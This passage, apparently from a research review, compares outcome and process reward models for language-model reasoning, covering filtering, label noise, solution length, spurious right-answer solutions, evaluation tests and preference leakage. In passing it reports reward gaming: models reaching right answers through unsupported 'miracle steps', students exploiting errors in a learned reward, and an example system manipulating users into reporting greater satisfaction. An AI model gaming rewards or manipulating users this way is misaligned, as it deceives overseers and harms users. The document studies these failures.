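**chance that the critique survives = (1 − d)ⁿ**

With d at 5%, a critique of a 5-step solution passes the filter 77% of the time, and a critique of a 20-step solution passes 36% of the time. If half the solutions have 5 steps and half have 20, then 68% of the remaining critiques concern short solutions, and the average solution length falls from 12.5 steps to about 9.7. A filter that checks only one final verdict doesn't automatically penalize length in this way, although long solutions may still be harder to judge.

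Lee and colleagues measured the actual shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in solution length needed to make one set's mix of lengths match the other's. In the example, it equals the drop in average length, about 2.75 steps. The distance between the unfiltered training data and the test set was 0.202. Filtering raised it to 0.532 for the generative ORM and 3.083 for the generative PRM. Engineering was the worst case, where only 13.5% of the PRM's critiques survived and the distance reached 12.735.

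In mathematics, filtering had the opposite effect, reducing the generative PRM's distance from 2.760 to 1.600. This is probably because solutions in PRM800K tend to be longer than those in ProcessBench, so removing long ones brought the training data closer to the test data. After filtering, the two generative models also had similar numbers of critiques, 35,666 for the PRM and 34,286 for the ORM. The same filter can therefore help a method on one benchmark and handicap it on another.

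The generative PRM was still slightly behind in mathematics, despite having more critiques and a better match in length, so the filter is unlikely to explain its whole deficit across the 14 subjects. The smaller number of critiques was probably not the main cause either, because when the team trained a separate model for each subject, with far less data, the generative models lost little accuracy and in some cases improved, while the discriminative ones lost a lot.

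The length shift is a better candidate. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where the shift was larger (correlation −0.625). But the gain was also smaller where solutions had more steps on average (−0.608). The filter tended to remove the most from subjects with long solutions, so these correlations cannot separate harm done by the filter from a general weakness on long solutions.

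### Noise and length as rival explanations

The filter cannot explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead, because discriminative models learn from labels alone, without critiques. Lee and colleagues suggest two other reasons, noisy step labels and longer solutions.

To study noise, they randomly reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of reversing each step label within those solutions. If half the solutions are affected and each of their labels has a 20% chance of reversal, about 10% of all labels end up wrong. The noise strongly affected the discriminative PRM's ability to tell right from wrong solutions on GSM8K, but affected the generative PRM's much less.

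The result makes label noise a plausible reason for the lost lead, but random reversals only crudely imitate a labelling model's errors. A real labelling model makes more mistakes on difficult steps and may repeat the same kind of mistake across many solutions, which a PRM could learn as if it were a rule. The generative PRM's robustness may also come partly from consensus filtering. If the labels were reversed before filtering, QwQ-32B's judgements would have conflicted with many of the false labels, and the filter would have removed them.

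The argument about length rests on the growth of error when a PRM multiplies its step scores. Let σ² be the average variance of a step's error. Errors at steps up to k apart may partly cancel, and ρ limits how strongly any two of them do so. Lee and colleagues show that, for the logarithm of the product over T steps,

**expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T**

If σ² is 0.04 and errors never cancel, the typical error is at least 0.45 for 5 steps and 0.89 for 20. At these minimums, the product is off by a factor of about 1.6 in the short solution and 2.4 in the long one. A generative PRM's critiques vary randomly, which adds to each step's error and raises the bound.

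For ORMs, the corresponding theorem gives an error bound that does not depend on solution length. But it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error is bounded regardless of length, which is most of what one would want it to prove. An ORM has to read the same long solution, so it could also become less reliable as the number of steps grows. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

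Those measurements give partial support. When the team grouped solutions by length, with 14 to 162 steps in the longest group, the PRMs' accuracy fell considerably more than the ORMs' as solutions got longer. Across subjects, however, the correlation between average length and gain over majority voting was close to zero for the discriminative PRM (−0.058), compared with 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only the generative PRM's does.

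The main experiments also used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, so the theorem doesn't describe them exactly. Switching the discriminative PRM to the product changed its best-of-16 results by less than half a point for all five generators.

The ORMs used the reasoning steps and did not rely only on memorized answers. Lee and colleagues tested this by taking mathematics solutions that had recovered from a mistake and replacing their intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance fell sharply.

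### Attempts at repair

Lee and colleagues tried to undo the damage by relabeling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the step labels, and by relaxing the filter. For a solution with the right answer, they kept critiques that approved every step. For a solution with the wrong answer, they kept critiques as long as the step labels contained an error somewhere, so a critique no longer had to find the same first error as the labels.

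| Generative model | Critiques kept | Length shift | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, original | 28.0% | 3.083 | 64.3% |
| PRM, new step labels | 44.0% | 3.265 | 64.8% |
| PRM, relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.001 | 64.8% |
| ORM | 51.1% | 0.532 | 70.0% |

The new labels and the relaxed filter each recovered many critiques, but neither raised the score by more than 0.6 points. The new labels made the length shift slightly worse, because most of the critiques they recovered were apparently of short solutions. The relaxed filter reduced the shift by about a third, but it was still nearly four times as large as the ORM's. In engineering, where the original filter had done the most damage, the relaxed filter raised the share of surviving critiques only from 13.5% to 14.1%.

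These failures count against the idea that the number of critiques was the main problem. They are less conclusive about length, because neither repair came close to matching the ORM's training data. The study does not include a cleaner test, which would train the generative ORM only on solutions that pass the PRM's filter, so that both models learn from the same number of critiques with the same mix of lengths. If the ORM kept its lead of almost six points in that test, the filter could not be the reason for it.

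With the new labels, the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 score rose from 65.55% to 66.57%, compared with 65.38% for the discriminative ORM. The PRM had been tied with the ORM and now led by 1.2 points, although it remained slightly behind with two or four candidates per question. The tie across 14 subjects was therefore partly due to the labelling model, and a better labeller might restore more of the lead that PRMs have in mathematics.

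Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean labels, and ORMs when labels are noisy or solutions are long. This is sensible advice for a builder who has to work with the labels at hand, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference between the methods comes from the labels.

### Step labels for tool use

Process supervision had a much larger advantage with synthetic step labels in a study of tool-using models. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 485 tasks that require a chain of actions, such as a web search followed by a calculation. People checked the steps and final answers in the benchmark. For the training data, GPT-4o instead reviewed each step that a small Llama model proposed and rewrote the bad ones. The Llama model then continued from the corrected version.

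The team applied several filters to this training data. It began with 75,000 generated tasks and kept only those on which four language models reached the same final answer. One of the four was GPT-4o, which also produced the labels, so it labelled only tasks where the other three models agreed with its answer. This probably made its labels more reliable than they would have been on harder tasks. On the benchmark, GPT-4o reached the right answer 58% of the time.

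Nath and colleagues also discarded every attempt that never reached a final answer, whether the Llama model worked alone or with GPT-4o's corrections. Unfinished attempts are the clearest examples of failure for training an ORM, but they may also contain many bad steps for training a PRM, so it is unclear which method lost more useful data. The rule probably removed many long attempts, since each was limited to 15 tool calls. The team also dropped unfinished attempts at test time, so neither reward model had to recognize them.

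The ORM was trained on 11,654 pairs of complete attempts, with the Llama model's original as the bad example and GPT-4o's corrected version as the good one. An original could count as bad because of a single rewritten step, even if its final answer was right. These labels therefore differ from ordinary outcome labels, which depend only on the final answer, and may have made the ORM's task harder. The PRM was trained on 14,932 pairs of single steps, with a rejected step and GPT-4o's replacement in each pair.

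Both reward models could therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of good tool use. Recognizing that style would be useless in the test, where a Llama model wrote all the candidates, and could have hurt either reward model. A control in which the same author wrote both the good and bad examples would show how much.

In the test, each reward model chose among 30 attempts at every task. With attempts from the original Llama model, the PRM's choices were right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. After the team fine-tuned the Llama model on the corrected attempts, the PRM's choices were right 60.25% of the time, 11 points above the ORM's.

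The PRM's result depends heavily on how the team combined its step scores.

| Rule for combining step scores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Highest | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

With the lowest step score or the product of the scores, the usual rules in mathematics, the PRM would have lost to the ORM by about 25 points. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average penalize an attempt for a wrong step even if the model later recovers, while the product favours short attempts. The highest score avoids both problems and usually comes from a late step. But it ignores every bad step as long as one step looks good, so the winning PRM worked more like an ORM trained on step labels than a check on the whole process.

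The team also tried four formats for the PRM's training labels, and the results ranged from 45.70% to 60.25%. The best format gave one label to each full step, including the tool's output. The worst labelled the parts of a step separately, left out the output, and scored below the ORM. The headline comparison is between a PRM using the format and rule that scored best on the benchmark and an ORM that had one format and needed no rule. For both models, the team chose from the same five learning rates using separate validation data.

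The choice of rule may also explain an apparent conflict with the findings on MMLU-Pro. On ToolComp, the PRM's advantage was largest on tasks that needed 9 to 12 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues found that PRMs did worse as solutions got longer. If a solution is scored by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores, one false alarm can give the whole solution a low score, and longer solutions have more steps where one can occur. If it is scored by its highest step score, a false alarm does no harm as long as another step scores well. The two studies also differ in their tasks, labellers and filters, so testing this explanation would require applying both kinds of rule to the same PRM and comparing the results at each length.

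## Final-answer checking as a training label and as a test

In most of these comparisons, a program that compares final answers both labels the solutions that train the ORM and grades the solutions that the finished reward models pick. A spurious solution passes both times because its final answer is right. In training it becomes a positive example that should have been negative, and in a best-of-N test it counts as a success for whichever model picked it.

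The second error may bias the two methods' scores by different amounts, which can hide or even reverse a real difference between them. Suppose a PRM picks a sound solution on 70% of problems and a spurious one on 4%, while an ORM picks a sound one on 66% and a spurious one on 9%. Final-answer grading would then score the ORM at 75% and the PRM at 74%. An ORM is likely to pick more spurious solutions because its training labels mark them as correct. Final-answer checking therefore makes the ORM worse at judging reasoning when it supplies the training labels, and hides part of that weakness when it serves as the test.

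*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. A label based only on the final answer rewards the wrong steps in the first group and penalizes the correct steps in the second. Any outcome label would penalize correct steps in failed solutions, but the wrong steps are rewarded because only the answer is checked.

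### The two error rates of 2022

Uesato and colleagues measured final answers and reasoning separately. Their reasoning error rate, which they call trace error, is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. For each model, two people rated each solution to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

The main comparison was between ways of training the generator. One generator imitated the written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision. Another learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and a third learned from solutions that an ORM scored highly. The last column of the table is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of those with sound reasoning.

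| Generator learned from | Final solution chosen by | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors among right answers | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |

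With majority voting, the first two generators differed by 1.2 points on final answers but by about 7.5 points on solutions that were both right and sound. The mask solution with "2 days in a day" came from the generator trained on final answers.

The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The first two generators have error rates of 4.8% and 7.9% when an error counts only if both raters marked it, and 18.0% and 31.7% when one rater is enough. Training on final answers looks worse by either standard, but the rates vary more with the standard than with the training.

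The difference in reasoning also appeared in final-answer errors once the models could decline to answer. When they skipped the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, these errors fell fivefold for the generator trained on written solutions and threefold for the one trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are sound, but say this needs more investigation.

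The generator in the last row of the table was given no written solutions beyond five examples in its prompt, and its ORM was trained only on final-answer labels. Yet its reasoning error rate was less than half that of the generator trained directly on final answers. The ORM's scores apparently tracked sound reasoning better than the labels it was trained on did.

### What an outcome reward model learns about steps

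Uesato and colleagues explain this by noting that their outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). The model predicts after every step whether the final answer will be right. Spotting a mistake is easier than working out the answer, so its predictions come to resemble step labels.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be particular to mathematics. After a mistake, an ORM's best prediction is the share of solutions with that mistake that still reach the right answer. If the share is 5%, the ORM learns to give the mistake a very low score, much as a step label would. If it is 70%, the ORM learns to score the step at about 0.7, though an annotator would still mark it as incorrect. An ORM can therefore stand in for a PRM only where mistakes usually lead to a wrong answer. Outside mathematics, undesirable steps may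 even improve the measured outcome, as in the paper's example of a system that manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction.

Harder mathematics also weakens the condition, because far more of the right answers there come from faulty reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 such errors, all made by a small model trained on final answers, into six kinds. Some are flukes, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others are habits that often lead to the right answer. If a problem asks for the largest area of a triangle, assuming the triangle is equilateral works whenever the largest one is equilateral. Similarly, testing a few cases gives the right rule whenever the pattern holds. Training an ORM on competition problems therefore encourages it to score these habits highly.

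A model may also produce the right answer without being able to derive it. Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle steps" for sudden jumps to a correct answer that the preceding reasoning doesn't support. They prompted the model for the answer alone and collected its 64 most likely guesses. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. In the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorization from pretraining is a likely contributor. If so, final-answer training rewards a recalled answer as much as a reasoned one.

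### Reading the solutions that a test counts as right

Mang and colleagues also show how checking the reasoning affects a comparison. They trained one generator on final answers and another on a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. They measured pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores | Gap |
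|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% | 26.0 points |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% | 35.9 points |

The final-answer test understated the benefit of supervising the reasoning by 9.9 points, because it counted more spurious solutions from the outcome-trained generator as correct. Pass@N is especially prone to this error, since a problem counts as solved if even one of 1,024 attempts reaches the right answer by luck.

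Best-of-N has the same weakness in a milder form. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions that reward models picked. The gap between automatic and human grading persisted as N grew. On AIME problems with N = 256, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model produced a smaller share of spurious picks than a 70-billion-parameter general Llama model. Spurious picks were also more common on harder problems. Reward models tested on different generators or problems can therefore get different amounts of undeserved credit. Testing them on the same candidates removes that difference, but one reward model may still pick more of the spurious solutions. Wang and colleagues did not test an ORM and a PRM on the same candidates, so their results don't show how unequal the credit would be.

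Published rates of faulty reasoning are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues count such slips as one of their six kinds of error.

Stronger generators make these errors less often, but the best models of 2025 still made them. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their small model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These questions are close to a worst case because the team chose ones likely to produce such errors.

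The PRM's 5.8-point lead on MATH in the large-scale 2023 experiment was a lead in correct final answers. Only the ORM was trained on labels that approve solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, so the PRM's lead in sound solutions was probably larger. People could check this by reading the solution each model picked for each of the 500 problems, at most 1,000 solutions in total.

### When two tests give opposite rankings

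Zhang and colleagues trained separate PRMs on labels from people, a judge model and the team's own rollouts. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding first errors, followed by the one trained on the judge model's labels and then the one trained on rollout labels. The order was reversed on best-of-8. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven benchmarks, with one of them, Minerva Math, also shown separately.

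| Solution chosen by | All seven | Minerva Math | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 41.2 | 70.4 |
| PRM, team's own rollouts | 65.9 | 41.9 | 70.0 |
| PRM, judge model | 65.3 | 39.0 | 69.7 |
| PRM, people (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 37.1 | 69.6 |
| PRM, Math-Shepherd rollouts | 64.3 | 36.8 | 68.9 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd did worse than the one trained on human annotation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the worst. The result is therefore not evidence that rollout labels in general are good for best-of-N.

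The reversal also rests on very small differences. The team's rollout-trained PRM and the human-labelled one are one point apart, and more than two-thirds of that gap comes from Minerva Math, where the difference is 13 of 272 problems. On the other six benchmarks the gap is 0.4 points. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote. With solutions from a larger generator, the PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K swapped ranks. Their best-of-8 scores were 69.5 and 69.4, although one scores nearly twice as high as the other at finding errors.

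Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreement between the tests:

- Generators write spurious solutions, and a PRM that correctly rejects them loses credit on best-of-N.
- A PRM that fails to notice the faulty reasoning gets credit it doesn't deserve. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 174 of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 19.
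- Some PRMs have come to judge the answer more than the steps. In four public PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The third point matters because the lowest step score largely decides a solution's rank, whether the team combines step scores by taking their minimum or their product. If the lowest score fell at random in a six-step solution, it would be on the final step only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher observed rate to optimizing PRMs for best-of-N. But at least three of the four PRMs were trained on labels derived from final answers, which could produce the same pattern. Once a solution has stated its answer, nothing is left to complete, so a rollout estimate for the last step records only whether the answer is right.

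The first two reasons are sound in principle but may not explain this reversal. If the rollout-trained PRM led because it tolerated spurious solutions, we would expect a large lead on OlympiadBench, where faulty reasoning behind right answers is common. But the human-labelled PRM was slightly ahead there, 44.0 to 43.6. Chance may better explain the rollout-trained PRM's one-point lead.

The choice of test matters much more for two larger models from the same team, an ORM and a PRM with 72 billion parameters each.

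| Test | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7-billion-parameter generator | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter generator | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Best-of-64, 7-billion-parameter generator | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | 38.9 | 78.3 |

The two models perform about equally on best-of-N, and the PRM performs far better on step-level tests. The models were also trained on different data, so neither result isolates the effect of the labels.

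### Rules for combining step scores

A best-of-N result for a PRM also depends on how the team combines step scores into one score per solution, though the choice made little difference in the 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. When they counted "neutral" steps as correct, they solved 78.2% of problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. When they counted those steps as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum.

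The gaps in the best-of-8 comparison are small enough that the rule could change the ranking. The next table gives averages over the same seven benchmarks. The first three PRMs share a 7-billion-parameter base model, and the fourth is a public model built on Llama.

| PRM | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
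| Labels on which judge and rollouts agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek (rollouts) | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

Rollout labels do better than human labels when solutions are scored by their last step, but worse under the other two scoring rules. The third PRM beats majority voting by 1.4 points when solutions are scored by the product of their step scores, but falls just behind it when they are scored by their last step.

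Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring a solution by its last step suits PRMs trained on rollouts because each of their scores forecasts the final answer. Suppose one solution gets forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gets 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first solution starts badly but looks more likely to be right by the end, so the last-step rule chooses it. The product and the minimum choose the second because the first solution's early low forecasts still count against it. For a PRM that scores whether each step is correct, an early low score indicates a mistake and should count. The argument is persuasive, but the results only partly support it. The last-step rule was the best for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd with this base model, but the worst for RLHFlow-Deepseek, which was also trained on rollouts.

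The product also rewards leaving steps out. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and nine to 0.63, so a solution can gain by omitting a step that the argument needs. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product for n steps, stays at 0.95. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tests this by deleting a necessary step from a solution while keeping the other candidates the same. The deletion changed the selection more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The final answer may still be right after such a deletion, so a final-answer test can miss the omission.

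*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four rules in mathematics and reports that the mean and the minimum worked well and the maximum poorly. But on the tool-use tasks of Nath and colleagues, the maximum was the only rule that beat the ORM, so no single rule is neutral across subjects. Results also depend on the number of candidates. In one experiment with a small PRM, accuracy on a set of grade-school problems fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 29.5% with 128, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the PRM scores too highly.

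Jia, Fang and colleagues followed earlier work in using the product of the step scores for some PRMs and the minimum for others. This is reasonable for the pipeline question, since builders would use each method as its designers recommend. For the label question, it would be better to report results for every PRM under every rule, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on the rule.

### High agreement and poor choices

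It might seem safer to skip best-of-N and measure how well a reward model's scores agree with reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then measured how much its choices improved on random ones:

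**recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)**

The result was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor responses from every model, and a judge that scores those responses low will have a good overall correlation even if it chooses badly among four responses to the same prompt. Within prompts the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

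The problem affects questions with objectively right and wrong answers as well as matters of taste. On 512 mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.38 and recovery was 30%. When there were two responses to choose from, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But with four responses and a weaker judge, recovery was 12.3% when the judge compared every pair and 26.2% when it scored each response separately.

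Landesberg studied general judges, but the argument also applies to step-level benchmarks, which pool solutions to many different problems too. A PRM could be good at finding errors on average and still be poor at ranking several attempts at the same problem. The PRM trained on PRM800K may be an example, since it found the most errors of the three but still did worse than majority voting.

Models that judge individual steps well are often also good at selecting among attempts. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, reports that models that judged steps more accurately also tended to judge final outcomes more accurately. A selector that chose among eight attempts at questions requiring tools, first filtering by outcome and then using step scores, improved results for every generator tested.

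### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the reward model is for.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting right answers that nobody needs explained | Best-of-N graded by final answer, with the intended generator, N and combining rule | Gives credit for spurious solutions |
| Getting solutions that people will study or rely on | Best-of-N, with people reading the picks | Slow, and raters disagree |
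| Showing a reviewer where a solution goes wrong | Finding first errors, with separate results for sound and flawed solutions | Doesn't test the ranking of candidates |
| Training a generator | Training one with each reward model, then measuring final-answer and reasoning errors | Expensive, and results may depend on the training method |
| Comparing whole systems on average | Agreement with reference scores across many prompts | Says little about choices within a prompt |

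Best-of-N results should also include majority voting, since a reward model that does worse than a vote adds nothing to the selection, and recovery where possible. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and the same condition applies to final-answer tests. Mathematical proofs don't meet this condition because they have no single answer to check. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone first has to translate the problem correctly.

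Step-level tests can favour one side too. An ordinary ORM isn't trained to locate errors, so a poor result on ProcessBench doesn't show that it would choose badly between solutions. The test also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For three of the methods they compared, Jia, Fang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on ProcessBench's own MATH problems, which may have slightly inflated those methods' scores. Choosing it on separate data would avoid this.

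## Baselines given weaker material: AI feedback and debate

A comparison can also mislead when one method starts from worse material than the other. When researchers compare AI feedback with imitation, the material includes the responses a model learns to imitate. When they compare debate with advice from a single model, the material is the arguments the judge hears.

### Teacher, critic and evaluator

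A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers can teach it to follow them through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to a set of instructions. Many developers add a second stage, learning from AI feedback. A stronger model picks the better of two responses to each instruction, and the developers train their own model to favour that response. Several popular open models improved substantially in this stage, so they seemed to learn something from feedback that they could not learn from imitation.

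In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) traced nearly all of this improvement to a mismatch in the data. They distinguish three roles for a strong model: a teacher writes the responses that the student model imitates, a critic picks the better of two responses during the feedback stage, and an evaluator grades the finished student. In common practice the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was GPT-4, a stronger model. A student trained by imitation alone therefore learned only from GPT-3.5, while a student that also received feedback learned from GPT-4 as well. Comparing the two students measures the combined benefit of feedback and access to a better model.

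### Giving both methods the same model

To separate these benefits, Sharma and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the teacher. They took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public dataset with responses by GPT-3.5, and collected new responses to them from GPT-4 and from Claude. The students came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

Both methods used the same instructions. Students trained by imitation alone used all of them for imitation, while students in the full pipeline used 10% for imitation and the other 90% for feedback. Earlier work had found that feedback works well only after some imitation. A test with Llama 7B also showed that imitating responses to all the instructions was only slightly better than imitating responses to 10% of them.

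In the feedback stage, the critic compared the teacher's response with the student's. The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model. Finally, the evaluator compared each student's responses with those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 new instructions. A student's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator preferred the student's response.

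With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, GPT-4's feedback raised win rates by more than 10 points for most students. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4 without the feedback stage worked as well as or better than the full pipeline with GPT-3.5 as the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

For Mistral 7B, feedback with DPO raised the win rate to about 71%, 14.4 points above the student that had only imitated GPT-3.5. Imitating GPT-4 raised it by roughly 20 points. Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the student write new responses during training. The best gain was only 3.4 points, which they thought might be due to their limited computing budget.

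Every comparison included the teacher's response, which helped the feedback pipeline, since the team had found that this worked better than comparing two of the student's own responses. But the team tuned imitation more, trying three learning rates for it and only one for DPO. More tuning of DPO might have narrowed imitation's lead, although the difference in tuning seems unlikely to explain why gains of over 10 points almost disappeared when the teacher changed.

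Llama 7B improved much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other students did, possibly because its own responses were too poor to learn from. To test this explanation, Sharma and colleagues swapped the feedback data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Student | Feedback on Llama 7B's responses | Feedback on Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

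Mistral's data raised either student's win rate by 2.6 points, but the students differed by 23.5 points with either dataset. Poor responses therefore explain little of Llama's result. The choice of student can determine the conclusion as much as the choice of teacher can. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback would have seemed nearly useless to a team that tested only Llama 7B and very effective to one that tested only Mistral 7B.

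### Why imitation can beat feedback

Imitation did this well even though the feedback came from the same model that graded the students. Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem called a bandit, in which a learner makes a single choice and receives a reward for it. Here the choice is among 100 possible responses ranked from worst to best. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses and ends up near the teacher's level. Another learns from 500,000 comparisons between pairs of the student's own responses, labelled with the true reward, and improves but remains well below the teacher.

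Feedback changes the probabilities of responses that the student already gives:

**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(learned reward / β)**

A smaller β lets the student move further from its old behaviour. Suppose the student's responses follow a bell curve centred on rank 40 with a standard deviation of 10 ranks, and the reward rises by 0.025 per rank. The formula moves the centre by 10² × 0.025 / β. With β at 0.1, as in the toy problem, the student moves up 25 ranks to 65, still below the teacher. If the standard deviation were 13 ranks, the student would move up 42 ranks to 82, above the teacher. Feedback can therefore beat imitation when the student sometimes writes very good responses that the critic can pick out.

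Halving β would double the move, but the student would then rely on the learned reward for responses it had hardly ever written. With a standard deviation of 10, only about one response in 30,000 reaches rank 80, so the comparisons provide little evidence about which responses are best at that level. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for not lowering β much in practice: a student can exploit errors in the learned reward.

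The toy problem fits the usual pipeline well. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's responses with those of a student that had imitated GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could identify the better response in each pair, but it could have written a better one than either.

Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback, which has a well-documented advantage over imitating human responses. People who write responses in bulk may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write good ones, yet still recognize a detailed, helpful response when they see it. People can therefore judge responses better than they write them, and this mismatch is a feature of human data, not just a result of which models a team used. People also usually find comparing responses easier than writing them, but a language model may need more computation to compare two long responses than to write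 one.

### Judges related to the training data

Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same prompt, as both critic and evaluator. They expected this to favour feedback, because the student trained on the preferences later used to grade it. However, the model that graded the best imitation students had also written the responses they imitated, which can favour imitation.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this kind of advantage preference leakage. It occurs when a judge scores a student too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The student picks up features of the generator's writing, such as style and formatting, and the judge scores those features highly whether or not they improve the response. In the formal definition, a related judge gives the student a higher average score than an equally capable,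 unrelated judge would.

Li and colleagues consider three ways the generator and judge can be related. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as GPT. To measure the effect on judging, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 instructions. They then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of responses and had the generators judge the copies against each other.

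With Mistral 7B as the student, GPT-4o preferred the responses of its own student over those of Gemini's student 55.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. When Gemini was the judge, GPT-4o's student won only 36.8% of the time. Changing the judge therefore changed the winner. The leakage score expresses how far each student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average over both judges, relative to that average. Here it is

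**½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] = 18.4%**

When two students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the change in win rate between judges, which is 18.3 percentage points here. The next table averages the leakage scores for GPT-4o and Gemini over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions.

| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
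|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's responses to the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's responses to different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

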